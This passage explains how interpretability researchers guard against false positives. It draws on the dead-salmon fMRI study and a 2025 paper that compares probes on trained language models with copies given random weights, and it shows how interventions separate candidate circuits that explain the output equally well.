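Researchers can also test a method on a system that they know lacks what they are looking for. In the best-known example, from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the photographs.

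A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. At a threshold that gives a false positive in one of every 1,000 tests, 10,000 tests should produce about ten false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that this correction solves only the easy part. The paper tests BERT, an early language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Some components of its activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict the answer better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a word like "terrible" is a good clue to whether a review is positive, and even random layers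 pass on some of that information.

Chance is therefore the wrong comparison for a probe. To make a better one, the researchers repeat the whole analysis on *B* networks with random weights and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01. The researchers used 100 for each of three probing tasks:

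| What the probe predicted | Model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | None, although all beat guessing |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle ones |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The later ones |

The probe on this small set of reviews could not show that training had added to BERT's information about whether a review is positive, though BERT may still have that information. The test on places separates what the model has from what training added more clearly, because the researchers randomised the layers but left the model's original word vectors unchanged. Those vectors explained about 45% of the variance in location before any layer processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers did somewhat better. A researcher who compared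 the probe only with guessing would credit the layers with information that was mostly in their input.

Different controls test different claims. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe could have got its score by fitting chance patterns in the data. Randomising a single block shows whether that block matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of these controls need no retraining, so they are practical even for large models. Heap and colleagues' comparison of sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers was a control of this kind. The chip's tuning curves were, in effect, another, because they came from transistors with no direct role in brightness.

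A control with random weights can't catch every mistake, because a real mechanism may have several equally good explanations. Suppose that units *A* and *B* in the OR circuit both copy the network's input, 0 or 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A circuit with only *A* then reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only *B*. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since they are the same size.

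A different experiment settles it. Give the network an input of 0 and force one unit to 1:

| What the researcher forces | Real output | Prediction from *A* alone | Prediction from *B* alone | Prediction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *B* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is right each time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the candidates until an experiment separates them. The units to force are obvious in this example, but in a large network a backup path may work only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the intervention that would expose it.
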